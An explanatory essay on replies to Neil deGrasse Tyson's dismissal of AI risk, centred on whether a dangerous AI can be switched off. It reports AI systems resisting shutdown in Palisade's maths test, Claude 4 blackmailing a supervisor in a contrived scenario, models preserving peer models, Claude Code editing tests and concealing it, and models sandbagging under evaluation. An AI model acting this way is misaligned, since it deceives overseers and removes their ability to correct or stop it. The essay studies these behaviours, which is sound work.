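# How AI safety writers answered Neil deGrasse Tyson on AI risk

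## Why Tyson told people not to fear AI

Neil deGrasse Tyson is an American astrophysicist and one of the best-known scientists in the United States. As director of the Hayden Planetarium in New York, he opened the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026). He also hosts StarTalk, a podcast that brings together scientists and comedians. When PBS (2018) interviewed him, he sat on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. From 2015 to the end of 2025, he told audiences that fears of an AI takeover were overblown. In March 2026 he changed his mind and called for a treaty against the most advanced systems, as TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* reported.

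The people he disagreed with for most of that time belong to the AI safety community, the researchers, writers and campaigners who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Their chief worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at every mental task. Most of them expect the danger to come from a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, rather than from AI hating anyone. In StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, Musk told Tyson that a superintelligence told to maximize human happiness might kill the unhappy and drug everyone else. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gave a more everyday example at the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), which Tyson chaired. He described a self-driving car that follows its instructions,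 but the instructions leave out what people care about most. The car runs over a cyclist, and its log shows that it did not swerve because swerving would have woken the passenger.

Tyson gave his reasons for calm piecemeal, in interviews and on panels, and often as jokes. He also gave airtime to the worried side, for instance in StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*. In May 2023, Fox News Radio summarized his view that some of the concerns were real, many were overblown, and the culture would adjust. He had several separate arguments for this view, some better than others.

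### Society absorbs new machines

Tyson most often argued from history. In March 2023, Musk and more than a thousand others signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 4 May, Tyson called a pause "completely unrealistic", according to Fox News' *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'*. In further comments to Fox News that month, he said he saw no need for alarm because scientists "did not go running for the hills" when computers overtook people at calculation. "We absorbed it," he said, describing how scientists handed over the arithmetic and went on to harder problems.

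He put the point more sharply the same year in Hunger for Wholeness' *Star-struck and AI Futures with Neil deGrasse Tyson (Part 1)*. Computers had been steering cruise missiles, choosing people's driving routes and beating champions at chess and Go, he said, and few people had panicked. The panic began when machines learned to write, a skill central to the liberal arts. He saw "no extra reason to freak out now". This is the strongest form of his argument because it explains the fear by people noticing a technology when it reaches their own trade, rather than by the danger the technology poses.

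One published answer concerns misinformation. Around June 2023 Tyson gave a keynote at Rev 4, a technology conference, where he dismissed the idea of AI overlords and said of the executives issuing warnings that "we presume they understand what they're talking about". InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt*, written by a commentator and not a safety researcher, named Tyson and objected that he presumed too much in trusting society to reject misinformation in the end. The objection is sound, given Tyson's own earlier remarks. In 2018 his remedy was to teach children how not to be duped, and a month before the keynote he told Fox News that fakes might become so good that "no one will trust the Internet anymore", in which case people could simply shut it down. Society would then have dealt with misinformation in a sense, but it would have lost the Internet. The objection doesn't address the larger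 part of his case, though, because someone could accept it and still think superintelligence is a fantasy.

A better answer had appeared eight years earlier, in the comments on a blog post defending Tyson, SelfAwarePatterns' *Should we fear AI?* (2015). The post grouped AI with nuclear weapons and new pesticides as another powerful technology to handle with care. A reader the blogger called DM replied, "A new pesticide cannot outwit us." All of Tyson's precedents are machines that don't change while people find and fix their faults. His favourite example at the American Museum of Natural History was the driverless airport tram, which people slowly got used to and now board without a second thought. Some safety researchers fear an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves its own design faster and faster. That might leave people no time to adjust. Wellman told the same audience that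 such an explosion was hard to rule out and also hard to rule in. The way people adapted to earlier machines is therefore rather poor evidence about superintelligence, though it is decent evidence about tools.

### New jobs replace old ones

Tyson took the same view of work. "Of course AI will replace jobs," he told Fox News in May 2023, but he said more people had jobs than ever before, and "none of them are making buggy whips". He thought it was a mistake to assume that a new kind of work doesn't exist because nobody can see it yet. If AI could compose a better opera than a person, he said, "bring it on", because people would still perform it and buy the tickets.

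Tyson had once been less relaxed about job losses. At the American Museum of Natural History in 2018, he cited a statistic that 70 percent of men drive some kind of vehicle for a living, though he suspected it was exaggerated, and asked whether anyone had thought about what self-driving vehicles would do to them. John Giannandrea, then head of search and AI at Google, replied that technology has always displaced jobs and that people find others, an answer Tyson himself gave five years later.

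Max Tegmark had given the counter-argument on the same stage. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. He said that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is by definition a machine that can do everything people can, so anyone who promises that there will always be jobs for humans is predicting that AI researchers will fail. He wasn't singling Tyson out. His argument holds, except that people may keep paying for some work because a human did it, as Tyson's opera audience does. The buggy whip example doesn't show whether jobs would remain after AGI, because the workers who stopped making whips moved to tasks that machines could not yet do.

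Tyson's last datable reassurance of the period was also about jobs. On 19 November 2025, in TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says A.I. Ain't Funny Enough to Replace Comics* (2025), he said that good comedians were safe because the jokes AI wrote for him were at "a bad dad-joke level". He was now calm because AI could not yet outdo human artists. This fits oddly with what he said about the opera in 2023, when he was calm because a machine that outdid them would do no harm.

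### Machines have no feelings and may never be conscious

In early 2015 HuffPost collected famous people's opinions on the dangers of AI, and the blog SelfAwarePatterns considered Tyson's the only one worth hearing. The blogger developed Tyson's idea, arguing that emotions are programming that animals acquired through evolution, while an AI will have only the motives that engineers give it. Without selfish emotions, the blogger argued, an AI would have no reason to take over the world.

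Three years later, at the American Museum of Natural History, Tyson described his "deepest skepticism" in related terms, saying "we don't really understand consciousness right now". He joked that the proof was in the bookstore, which has shelves of books on consciousness and about two on gravity. In his view, nobody was entitled to declare that a smart enough computer would become conscious.

Wellman immediately replied that he did not understand consciousness either, but that it was probably irrelevant, since people would still have to deal with an entity that could do any job as well as they could. Tegmark agreed. When a child in the audience asked a little later about machines with emotions, Tegmark said that nobody would want to be chased by a heat-seeking missile, even if it felt nothing.

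DM's comments on the blog describe two programs that had no feelings but still satisfied the letter of a request while defeating its purpose. One was an evolutionary program, which breeds designs by trial and selection, that engineers set to produce a circuit that put out a clean sine wave. The winning circuit's wires acted as an antenna and picked up a sine wave from a nearby source instead of generating one. The other program had to design a jointed robot body that would cover as much ground as possible in a fixed time, and one of its solutions was a tower that fell over. DM concluded, "contra Tyson", that the safest course might be to give AI some friendly emotions. The blogger replied that people would make a powerful AI explain its plan first and would keep the option of telling it to stop.

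These replies succeed because they show that the fear of AI never depended on its being conscious or malicious. Tyson's only remaining defence is his prediction that people will be careful.

The Quartz news article *What we miss about AI when we're worried about killer robots* criticized Tyson's choice of subject at the 2018 event, not his lack of worry about superintelligence. It complained that he had steered the panel towards science fiction, asking for instance whether robots might one day resent their makers for kicking them, and away from the algorithms that judges and police departments already used. The article was, if anything, more dismissive of killer robots than Tyson was.

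### Earlier dates for doom have passed

The failed-predictions argument appears in the StarTalk episode *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, which came out after Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever* criticized Silicon Valley's plans for the future. The transcript has no speaker labels, but Tyson apparently looked up when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, becomes conscious, which is 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. *Soylent Green*, in which people unknowingly eat one another, is set in 2022.

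Dates from films are weak evidence for this argument. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, had given a better example at the 2018 debate. After the computer scientist Bill Joy began writing in 2000 about robots as a threat to humanity, reporters called her company, which was building a vacuum cleaner, to ask what sort of human robots it was making.

Things I Know Nothing About's *Dear Neil deGrasse Tyson, You're Wrong About the Singularity*, a podcast by commentators rather than safety researchers, answered the Becker episode point by point. It argued that old forecasts of AI breakthroughs failed because the hardware and algorithms were primitive, whereas today's forecasts rest on systems that already pass bar exams and design proteins. That is a reasonable reply to people who say AI never arrives, though it is not quite what the StarTalk hosts were joking about. A simpler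 reply is that missed dates are a reason to distrust predicted dates, but much weaker evidence about whether the event will ever happen. In the case of human extinction, nobody would be left to record a correct forecast.

### AI can be kept to narrow tasks

In April 2023 Tyson told the interview channel VladTV that people could avoid killer robots by limiting each AI to a handful of tasks and doubling the effort put into firewalls, We Got This Covered reported in *'So you compartmentalize it'*. He compared limiting an AI's tasks to the way "you don't give the coffee maker control over your car", which means that a faulty coffee maker can ruin only the coffee.

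Nobody appears to have published a reply to this argument as he put it. But he had heard the main objection five years earlier at the American Museum of Natural History, when he asked who would buy a machine with general intelligence if industry could sell a specialized product for each need. Tegmark answered, "Well, everybody." By May 2023 Tyson himself was describing a single product, ChatGPT, as fit to write manuals, brochures, figure captions and wiki pages, and saying that students used it for their term papers. DM had raised a related problem on the blog, that people might slowly get used to letting AI do more and more.

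Compartments are good engineering but a weaker reason not to worry, because they protect people only if every developer and customer keeps to them, and ignoring them can be profitable. The advice also implies that an AI without compartments could be dangerous, which Tyson seems to have accepted. He closed the Becker episode by comparing technology to a horse that runs wild until somebody harnesses it.

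### Exponential growth levels off

Becker, who has a doctorate in computational cosmology, made most of this argument. He was arguing against the idea of the singularity, the moment around 2045 when, according to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, accelerating technology will move beyond human control. In StarTalk's transcript, Becker replies that the one law of nature about exponential trends is that they end. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power on a chip, lasted as long as it did because companies kept spending more on each doubling, and it stopped because nobody can make a silicon transistor smaller than a silicon atom. He added that intelligence is not a single number that a machine can increase.

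One of the hosts, probably Tyson, objected mildly that gains in efficiency might offset the limits on energy, since a computer that could barely do arithmetic once needed a roomful of cooling equipment. He then sided with Becker, saying that in nature diminishing returns are more likely than endless acceleration.

Things I Know Nothing About offered two replies. The first was that each technology levels off, but a new one takes over before the old one is finished. That has often been true of computing, but the reply itself assumes that a trend will continue. The second, much stronger reply was that growth can pass human level before it reaches a ceiling. Tegmark had made the same case in 2018, when he said that the width of the birth canal limits human intelligence. Tyson himself explained to the audience that a bigger-headed baby would have killed its mother. Data centers have no such limit.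 Ruchir Puri of IBM told the same audience that the brain runs on about 20 watts, compared with 250 for a single graphics chip. Puri meant that machines had a long way to go, but the brain's figure also shows that physics allows human-level thought on very little power.

The podcast credited Tyson with the view that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, but the remark in the transcript was about exponential growth in nature. It also rebutted the claim that the brain is not a computer, which nobody in the episode makes. It works better as a reply to doubters of the singularity in general than to Tyson. Becker's point weakens Kurzweil's timetable but does not show that AI will stop short of superintelligence.

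### A machine can be unplugged

The off-switch argument is the claim that a dangerous AI is no great threat because people can turn it off. This could hold even if the other arguments failed, since an AI with the wrong goals and no apparent limit to its abilities would still run on electricity, and people could cut the power without understanding how it thinks. The earliest datable version linked to Tyson comes from the Musk episode, which StarTalk's *Sunday* (2015) announced for 22 March 2015. His co-host that day, the science presenter Bill Nye, said that somebody is "shoveling the coal" behind every computer, and asked what would happen if people unplugged it. In the unlabelled transcript, a speaker who was probably Tyson tells Nye "I kinda agree with you" and then says, "At some point, you just unplug the dude." Fortune quotes Nye making the same argument in 2016. According to Motherboard's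 *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots*, Tyson himself raised the obvious objection, telling Nye that people like Musk expect a superintelligent machine to stop anyone from pulling the plug, which Nye thought was "a solvable problem".

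## Can a dangerous AI simply be switched off?

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked how hard that would be. The off-switch argument assumes that people notice the danger in time, that somebody has the authority and the will to shut the system down, that the switch reaches every running copy, and that the system does not interfere.

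Tyson and Nye's 2015 exchange was mainly about an AI interfering with attempts to switch it off, as is most of the research. Almost none of the research mentions Tyson. The researchers were answering an argument roboticists had made before he did.

### Why a machine might resist

In 2008, Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who was later a guest on StarTalk, set out the case for expecting an AI to interfere with attempts to switch it off. His case rests on instrumental incentives, which are reasons to want something, such as staying switched on, because it helps with almost any other goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summed up the idea by saying that if your goal is to play good chess, you should try to stay on, because you play no chess when you are off.

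A robot can have reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. A robot that ranks possible futures by how much good chess it plays in them would rank a future in which somebody unplugs it near the bottom, because it would play no more chess. It would therefore favor actions that keep its power on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an essay on Omohundro's website, applies this reasoning to the answer roboticists often give nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist serves its goal best, because a goal that covers only chess includes no penalty for murder.

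Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game, makes the argument more briefly by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the same line on Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense, and added that an AI needs no survival instinct to see this. This answers the blogger who defended Tyson in 2015 by arguing that an AI without selfish emotions would have no motive to take over.

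But the argument has gaps. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), David Thorstad points out that an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision) may have many goals at once. Staying on may serve one of them and damage another, such as respect for what people want. The argument also has to hold in the cases that matter, when the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would wreck many goals.

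Omohundro showed that an AI system would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, but not that this incentive would outweigh its other goals. That depends on what the other goals are. An off switch is therefore a poor substitute for alignment, because it works best on systems whose other goals are already roughly right.

### What an uncertain machine would do

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the question as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action that might help or harm the person, and it moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, leaving the person free to press the off switch.

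Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

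A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting. If the person sometimes presses the switch by mistake, the robot does better by disabling the switch than by waiting.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
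| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

With these stakes, the robot should defer only while it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 60 percent confident, it can defer to someone who is wrong almost 40 percent of the time, but if it is 95 percent confident, the person must be wrong less than 5 percent of the time. This is a problem for superintelligence, which would have better judgement than whoever held the switch, except perhaps about what that person wanted. Sometimes the robot would be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

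Corrigibility means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting. Under the definition Soares and colleagues gave in 2015, a corrigible system also doesn't deceive its programmers, and it tends to repair its safety measures if they break. They tried to make a system corrigible when it already had a goal, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and pressing the switch itself. The off-switch game improves on this by giving the robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

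But the game assumes that the robot already aims at the person's good, which is the hardest part. The chess robot doesn't, so it would treat a press of the switch only as an interruption. The game also makes the press the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it wanted to know and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between too little doubt, which gives a robot less reason to let people switch it off, and too much, which makes it too inefficient to be useful.

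The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcomes in which it stays on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that the proof describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. He argues that a request to shut down is a warning that something may be badly wrong, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes will take it into account, much as his dog drops something disgusting when told to. That's a fair reply, but it works only if the AI, like the dog, cares about its owner's wishes.

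Another approach is to train agents to have no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in small grid worlds, where the agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a longer one, even when the longer game would let it collect far more coins. A company might not want an agent that passes up gains this way.

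### What shutdown tests have found

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive test so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

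Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if that interrupted its task lowered the figure to 67 percent, and telling it that shutdown took priority over literally everything else lowered it to 2 percent.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers at Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in Palisade's test because its instructions were unclear. They read the model's reasoning and found a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. When they stated plainly that shutdown came first, the resistance stopped. According to Thorstad, it also stopped in all three models they tried when they explained that the model was about to be wiped and replaced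 by a more capable one. A system with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most in that case.

The DeepMind team is probably right about the cause, but the finding is less comforting than it sounds. Omohundro's chess robot also resists only to continue its task, so "it was just trying to finish the job" is roughly what we should expect from his argument. The tests also show that in most current models a clear order overrides the incentive to resist. But the order has to be clear, and someone who gives an AI a long task may never think to mention shutdown. Thorstad adds that the maths test put nobody in danger, that it was a single task, and that the problem lay largely with one of the thirteen models, Grok 4.

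Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the model's behaviour in a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic found that explicit warnings in the prompt did not reliably stop this kind of behaviour. The scenario is contrived and is weak evidence of how often a deployed model would do this, but it shows that a model can turn from finishing its task to pressuring the person who can shut it down.

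In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, a behaviour the researchers call peer preservation. It was more common when a model had information that other models existed. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying how people protect one another in the training text, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Tyson's 2026 panel at the American Museum of Natural History that people will control AI by using other AI, and either explanation would be a problem for that approach.

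### Whether current models have goals at all

Schmidt raised a more basic objection on the same stage. A language model predicts the next word, he said, and "it doesn't set its own objective function", meaning the goal it tries to achieve. He argued that people set that goal, and that if a model cheats, they can tell it to do all the steps and it will. Soares replied, "Sometimes." Tyson joked to Soares that, by Schmidt's reasoning, "it's your fault that it cheated".

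Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, agreed with Schmidt that today's models have no goals. She said a model is an equation that turns a question into an answer, and that training it on more data will not make it pursue goals. Engineers would have to build other systems around it that let it remember things and take actions.

Soares answered that developers grow these systems rather than program them line by line, and that drives appear that nobody asked for. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. (The museum's transcript evidently credits this passage to Schmidt by mistake.) When asked to write a program that passes certain tests, Claude Code sometimes edits the tests to make them easier. When the user complains, it agrees that this wasn't what they wanted, but it may then do it again and hide it better. Soares concluded that the model did not lack information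 about what the user wanted, so something else was driving its behavior.

That is decent evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, though it doesn't show that a model has lasting aims of its own. Who is right hardly matters for the off switch, because the chess robot resists being switched off even though a person gave it its goal. Omohundro was worried about exactly the situation Schmidt describes with "We say what it wants".

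Rush's objection is more fundamental, because an equation that answers one question and stops has no goal that switching it off would block. But companies are already building the machinery she described, and she herself forecast that models in 2030 would respond to requests like "achieve this objective".

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, told Tyson and his co-hosts in StarTalk's *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton* that once people turn models into agents that can set sub-goals, the agents "very quickly develop the sub-goal of surviving". Palisade's results suggest that this claim is too strong, since clear instructions nearly eliminated resistance to shutdown even in the three models that had resisted about nine times in ten.

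### Whether anyone would notice, and act

Even if an AI leaves its off switch alone, the switch is useless until somebody sees a reason to press it. At the 2026 debate, Schmidt conceded that large models develop new abilities that nobody knows how to test beforehand. He said companies find the problems after release and fix them fairly quickly. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard replied that outsiders often have to find the problems for them. After Facebook promised to fix advertising software that broke fair housing rules, her students showed that the fix was worse than the original. Soares accepted that fixing problems afterwards is fine while the systems are "a lot dumber than the humans", but not if companies keep making them smarter. Hinton also worried that a model that detects it is being tested may act less capable than it is, which he calls the Volkswagen effect.

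Someone must also be willing to switch the AI off. In The Singju Post's (2026) transcript of Hinton's interview, Tyson's co-host Gary O'Reilly asked why people don't just unplug a lying AI. Hinton replied that AIs are already almost as good as people at persuasion and will soon be better. "They'll be able to persuade us not to turn them off," he said, even if all they can do is talk. He compared it to working for a class of three-year-olds who are officially in charge, where anybody could take over by promising free candy. Tyson was in the room and had just described changing his mind about locking an AI in a box, but Hinton was not rebutting anything Tyson had said about unplugging.

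Sam Harris had answered the off-switch argument several years earlier, during the Covid pandemic, in the *Sam Harris* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, without mentioning Tyson. He called the off switch a "cartoon" picture and a failure to imagine what greater intelligence involves. He compared people to birds, which are always in danger that humans will find something they care about more than birds. The comparison is vivid, but it doesn't explain how the switch would fail.

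Earlier in the same conversation, Harris gave a more specific reason: a machine that seemed conscious could tell people that turning it off would be murder, and they might believe it. Fridman replied that people will have to trust AI as it takes on responsibility, so it will be developed under supervision and with safety switches built in. That is plausible for a self-driving car. Harris answered that some clever, well-meaning people are also reckless and will start something without knowing what it will do.

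An AI may not need to persuade people to leave it on, because shutting it down can do harm. Hinton expects hospitals to use AI for diagnosis and for deciding when to send patients home. In the off-switch game, switching off is worth 0. If a hospital depended on the system and switching it off were worth −12, a sensible manager would let an action worth −10 go ahead.

Competition adds to the pressure. Soares said that people at AI companies tell themselves there is a good chance the technology kills everybody, but that they have to build it because they are better than the next guy. Earlier in the debate, another panellist had described companies as driven by profit, and Schmidt replied that shareholder value is destroyed when all humans are dead. He's right that no company wants that outcome, but a company would have to decide whether to switch off its AI on incomplete evidence, and one that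 did so over a false alarm would lose customers to rivals that kept going.

### Whether the switch reaches every copy

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The developer can stop running its own copy but cannot recall the others. Hinton also told Singju Post readers and StarTalk listeners that anyone with the weights can quickly undo the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Switching off a published model would therefore require everyone running a copy to shut it down, and some of them may not want to.

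The best reply is that large models still need a great deal of hardware. Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California told the 2026 panel that the big technology companies were spending $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year. She was criticizing its use of energy, water and minerals, but the scale she described also supports the off-switch argument, because huge data centers are hard to hide and easy to disconnect. Companies also withdraw models regularly. Schmidt said a model lasts three or four months before a better one replaces it.

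Switching off a dangerous AI is a good answer today if the model runs only in its developer's data centres. When asked what stops AI systems from copying themselves, Hinton first said "Nothing", then added that they would need access to computers and that "people are still in charge of that". He said that an AI that gained control of the data centres could copy itself as much as it liked. The off switch therefore protects people only while they control the machines, and a superintelligence that wanted to stay on would have a strong reason to take control before anyone tried to switch it off.

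## How Tyson's position changed

Tyson announced his change of mind on 17 March 2026, in the closing minutes of the Asimov debate he was hosting. He had already dropped one of his reassurances. In his StarTalk interview with Hinton, published online before the debate, he said he had changed his mind about locking a dangerous AI in a box.

### The AI box

The AI box is a thought experiment about whether an AI could persuade its keeper to release it. The AI is cut off from the world and can only talk to the keeper, who is able to release it but intends not to.

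People can act out the scenario of an AI trying to talk its way out of a box, with one person playing the AI and another its keeper. If the keeper gives in, human resolve is not a reliable safeguard, because a superintelligence would be more persuasive than the person playing it. If the keeper holds out, that proves much less, because a superintelligence might find an argument the player missed. Neither result shows that an AI would want to leave. People also build AI to use its answers, so even an AI that is never let out affects the world whenever someone acts on what it says.

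Developers have not kept their systems in boxes. At the debate, a speaker (evidently Soares, though the transcript credits Schmidt) recalled people assuring him that nobody would be dumb enough to put a dangerous AI on the Internet. He said things often go wrong because "people just rush to do the craziest stuff".

### The debate of 17 March 2026

Early in the debate Tyson asked Soares what "it" was in the title of a book Soares had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said it was superintelligence, according to the transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026). He said companies want an AI smarter than Einstein and want to run a million copies of it in a data centre. He thought people worried too much about whether anyone would hand AI a gun. Nobody gave humans guns either, he argued, yet 10,000 humans dropped naked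 on the savanna would eventually develop nuclear weapons. He thinks the companies are trying to automate that ability. If he's right, Tyson's 2023 advice to limit each AI to a few tasks would fail against a superintelligence, because it could make the tools its owners had withheld.

Schmidt defended the companies after the other panellists had spoken. He said they knew the dangers and had large groups working on ethics, measurement and controls. He added that in the end "there will be AI that controls AI", and Tyson asked what could go wrong.

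Soares answered that the danger comes from an AI's indifference to people. He said today's models pick up unintended drives because developers grow them, but are too dumb to do much harm. He argued that a far smarter model that could invent its own technology would remake the world for its own purposes, as humans did, and "we die as a side effect". Wellman and Tegmark had made much the same point to Tyson in 2018.

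Tyson then asked Schmidt whether he was calm because people had wrongly predicted the end of the world 20 times before, an argument Tyson had once made himself. Schmidt said instead that Soares's story depends on discoveries nobody has made. But he also named a red line, recursive self-improvement, where a system begins to learn on its own. At that point, he said, humanity would have to decide what to allow, and he expected serious regulation. He said there was plenty of evidence that superintelligence could be contained, though he didn't give any. If people could not shape it around human values, he said, "we should stop and regulate it". He and Soares therefore both accept that there is a point at which people should stop, but they disagree about how close it is and whether anyone will stop there.

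Schmidt and Soares next disagreed about testing. Schmidt said of new models that "you can't test for everything", and Soares used this as an argument against him. He asked the audience to imagine engineers building a nuclear power plant in their town. When asked why they expect the benefits and not a meltdown, the engineers say they have two crack teams, one trying to work out what is going on inside the plant and the other measuring whether it is currently exploding. The first team stands for interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, and the second for the evaluations that companies run to see how dangerous a model is.

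Rush disputed the comparison. She said researchers know exactly what happens inside a model because it is an equation they can write down, though it would fill a stack of paper a mile high. In her view, the difficulty is explaining the equation in terms people understand, and there is no mind inside to discover. She is right about the equation, but that is little reassurance, since someone who can write down every term may still be unable to predict what the model will do. Another panellist later made a similar point in reply to the idea that AI is safe because it is only mathematics, saying that a house cat is just biochemistry and can't kill you, "but that doesn't mean that tigers are fake".

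Tyson still suspected that a system trained on what everybody else had done could not be truly creative. AI can paint a scene as Van Gogh would have, he said, but what would it do if he asked for the style of no artist who has ever lived? A panellist answered with an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night, and Johannes Kepler later found the laws of planetary motion in those records. An AI trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal cannot look at the sky, so to predict it well, it has to discover the laws, which Brahe never did. The panellist left open whether AI had got that far, but said that GPT-5.1 had already made some new contributions to physics. This is a good answer because it shows that learning to predict what people wrote can require knowing more than they knew.

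Not everyone on the panel was moving towards Soares's view. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, called a killer Terminator speculative fiction and said job losses were a much more significant problem. Tyson replied, "No, it's not," then said he was kidding. Soares accepted that jobs, schools and autonomous weapons were real problems. He asked people on every side of those arguments to "join hands on the part where we don't die to a rogue superintelligence". Tyson thought the panel had good agreement on that.

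Tyson ended by asking each panellist to describe 2030. Soares hoped that world leaders would be putting in place a treaty against rushing to smarter-than-human AI. He said the rest of the world need not look very different. People could keep self-driving cars, the drug discovery done with AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins) and even autonomous weapons if they wanted them. He thought such a treaty would be easier than nuclear arms control. Schmidt, who spoke last, bet that American democracy would survive and pass laws to deal with the excesses. He said everyone would have an AI assistant, and "you can turn it off if you don't like it".

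Tyson replied, "I have to agree with Nate," and did not address the off switch. He called that branch of AI lethal, said "no one should build it", and said everyone needed to agree to that by treaty. He added that treaties are imperfect but are the best humans have.

### What he conceded and what he kept

Tyson changed his mind about one kind of AI. Just before he sided with Soares, he listed technologies that had once amazed him, including chess computers, Siri and GPS directions. He said "we absorb" each advance, as he had told Fox News in 2023. He expected much more AI to become part of ordinary life by 2030, and he wanted work on new medicines to continue. TechRadar correctly reported that he was not worried about better chatbots or image generators.

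His concession is still large, because he once expected society to absorb whatever came next and now accepts that superintelligence is an exception. But he did not say when superintelligence might arrive or how likely it was. It is hard to tell how sure he was, because in the same speech he said that artificial general intelligence "may be dangerous" and, shortly afterwards, that the branch was lethal. He did not say which of Soares's arguments had persuaded him, and the reasoning he gave was about how the world would respond to the danger.

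Tyson had already supported limits on AI in lethal decisions. During the debate, he and Schmidt described a code of ethics for such uses that they had helped draft on the Defense Innovation Board. The code required any use to be tested, limited in time and space, and overseen by a human. The Pentagon adopted it. Tyson said he was proud of the code and that the board had acted because it knew AI would make mistakes. However, the code bound only the United States, while a ban on superintelligence would also have to bind its rivals.

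Tyson's faith in treaties is newer. In an August 2018 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, transcribed in The Singju Post (2018), he called the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 a beautiful document but asked why anyone should trust people who couldn't stop killing each other on Earth to keep a promise not to do it in space. "I don't have that much confidence in human conduct," he said. In 2026 he explained why he had become more hopeful only by pointing to the Cold War.

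### Whether the danger would show itself in time

Tyson argued that the Cold War wound down partly because both sides understood mutual assured destruction. If the Soviet Union fired its missiles, the United States would see them coming and fire back, and everybody would die. In Tyson's account, this understanding led the two sides to negotiate. He was fairly confident that the same would happen with superintelligence "as those dangers become more and more real".

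This requires the danger to become obvious while people can still act on it. Nuclear weapons met that condition because the world saw them destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and most of humanity survived to negotiate. Even so, the superpowers did not agree to cap their long-range missiles until 1972. If Soares is right about superintelligence, humanity would not survive the first full demonstration of the danger.

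Tyson gave Rogan a better example of the problem than the Cold War. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, and flying window glass injured about a thousand people who had gone to look at the flash. Tyson called it "a shot across our bow." He told Rogan that five years later engineers had good plans for deflecting an asteroid, but nothing was in place and building something would take perhaps ten years. Preparation was this slow even though nobody disputed the physics and no company was making money from asteroids. NASA deflected a small asteroid in a test in 2022, nine years after the warning. Sweeney told the 2026 panel that AI changes within months while policy takes years.

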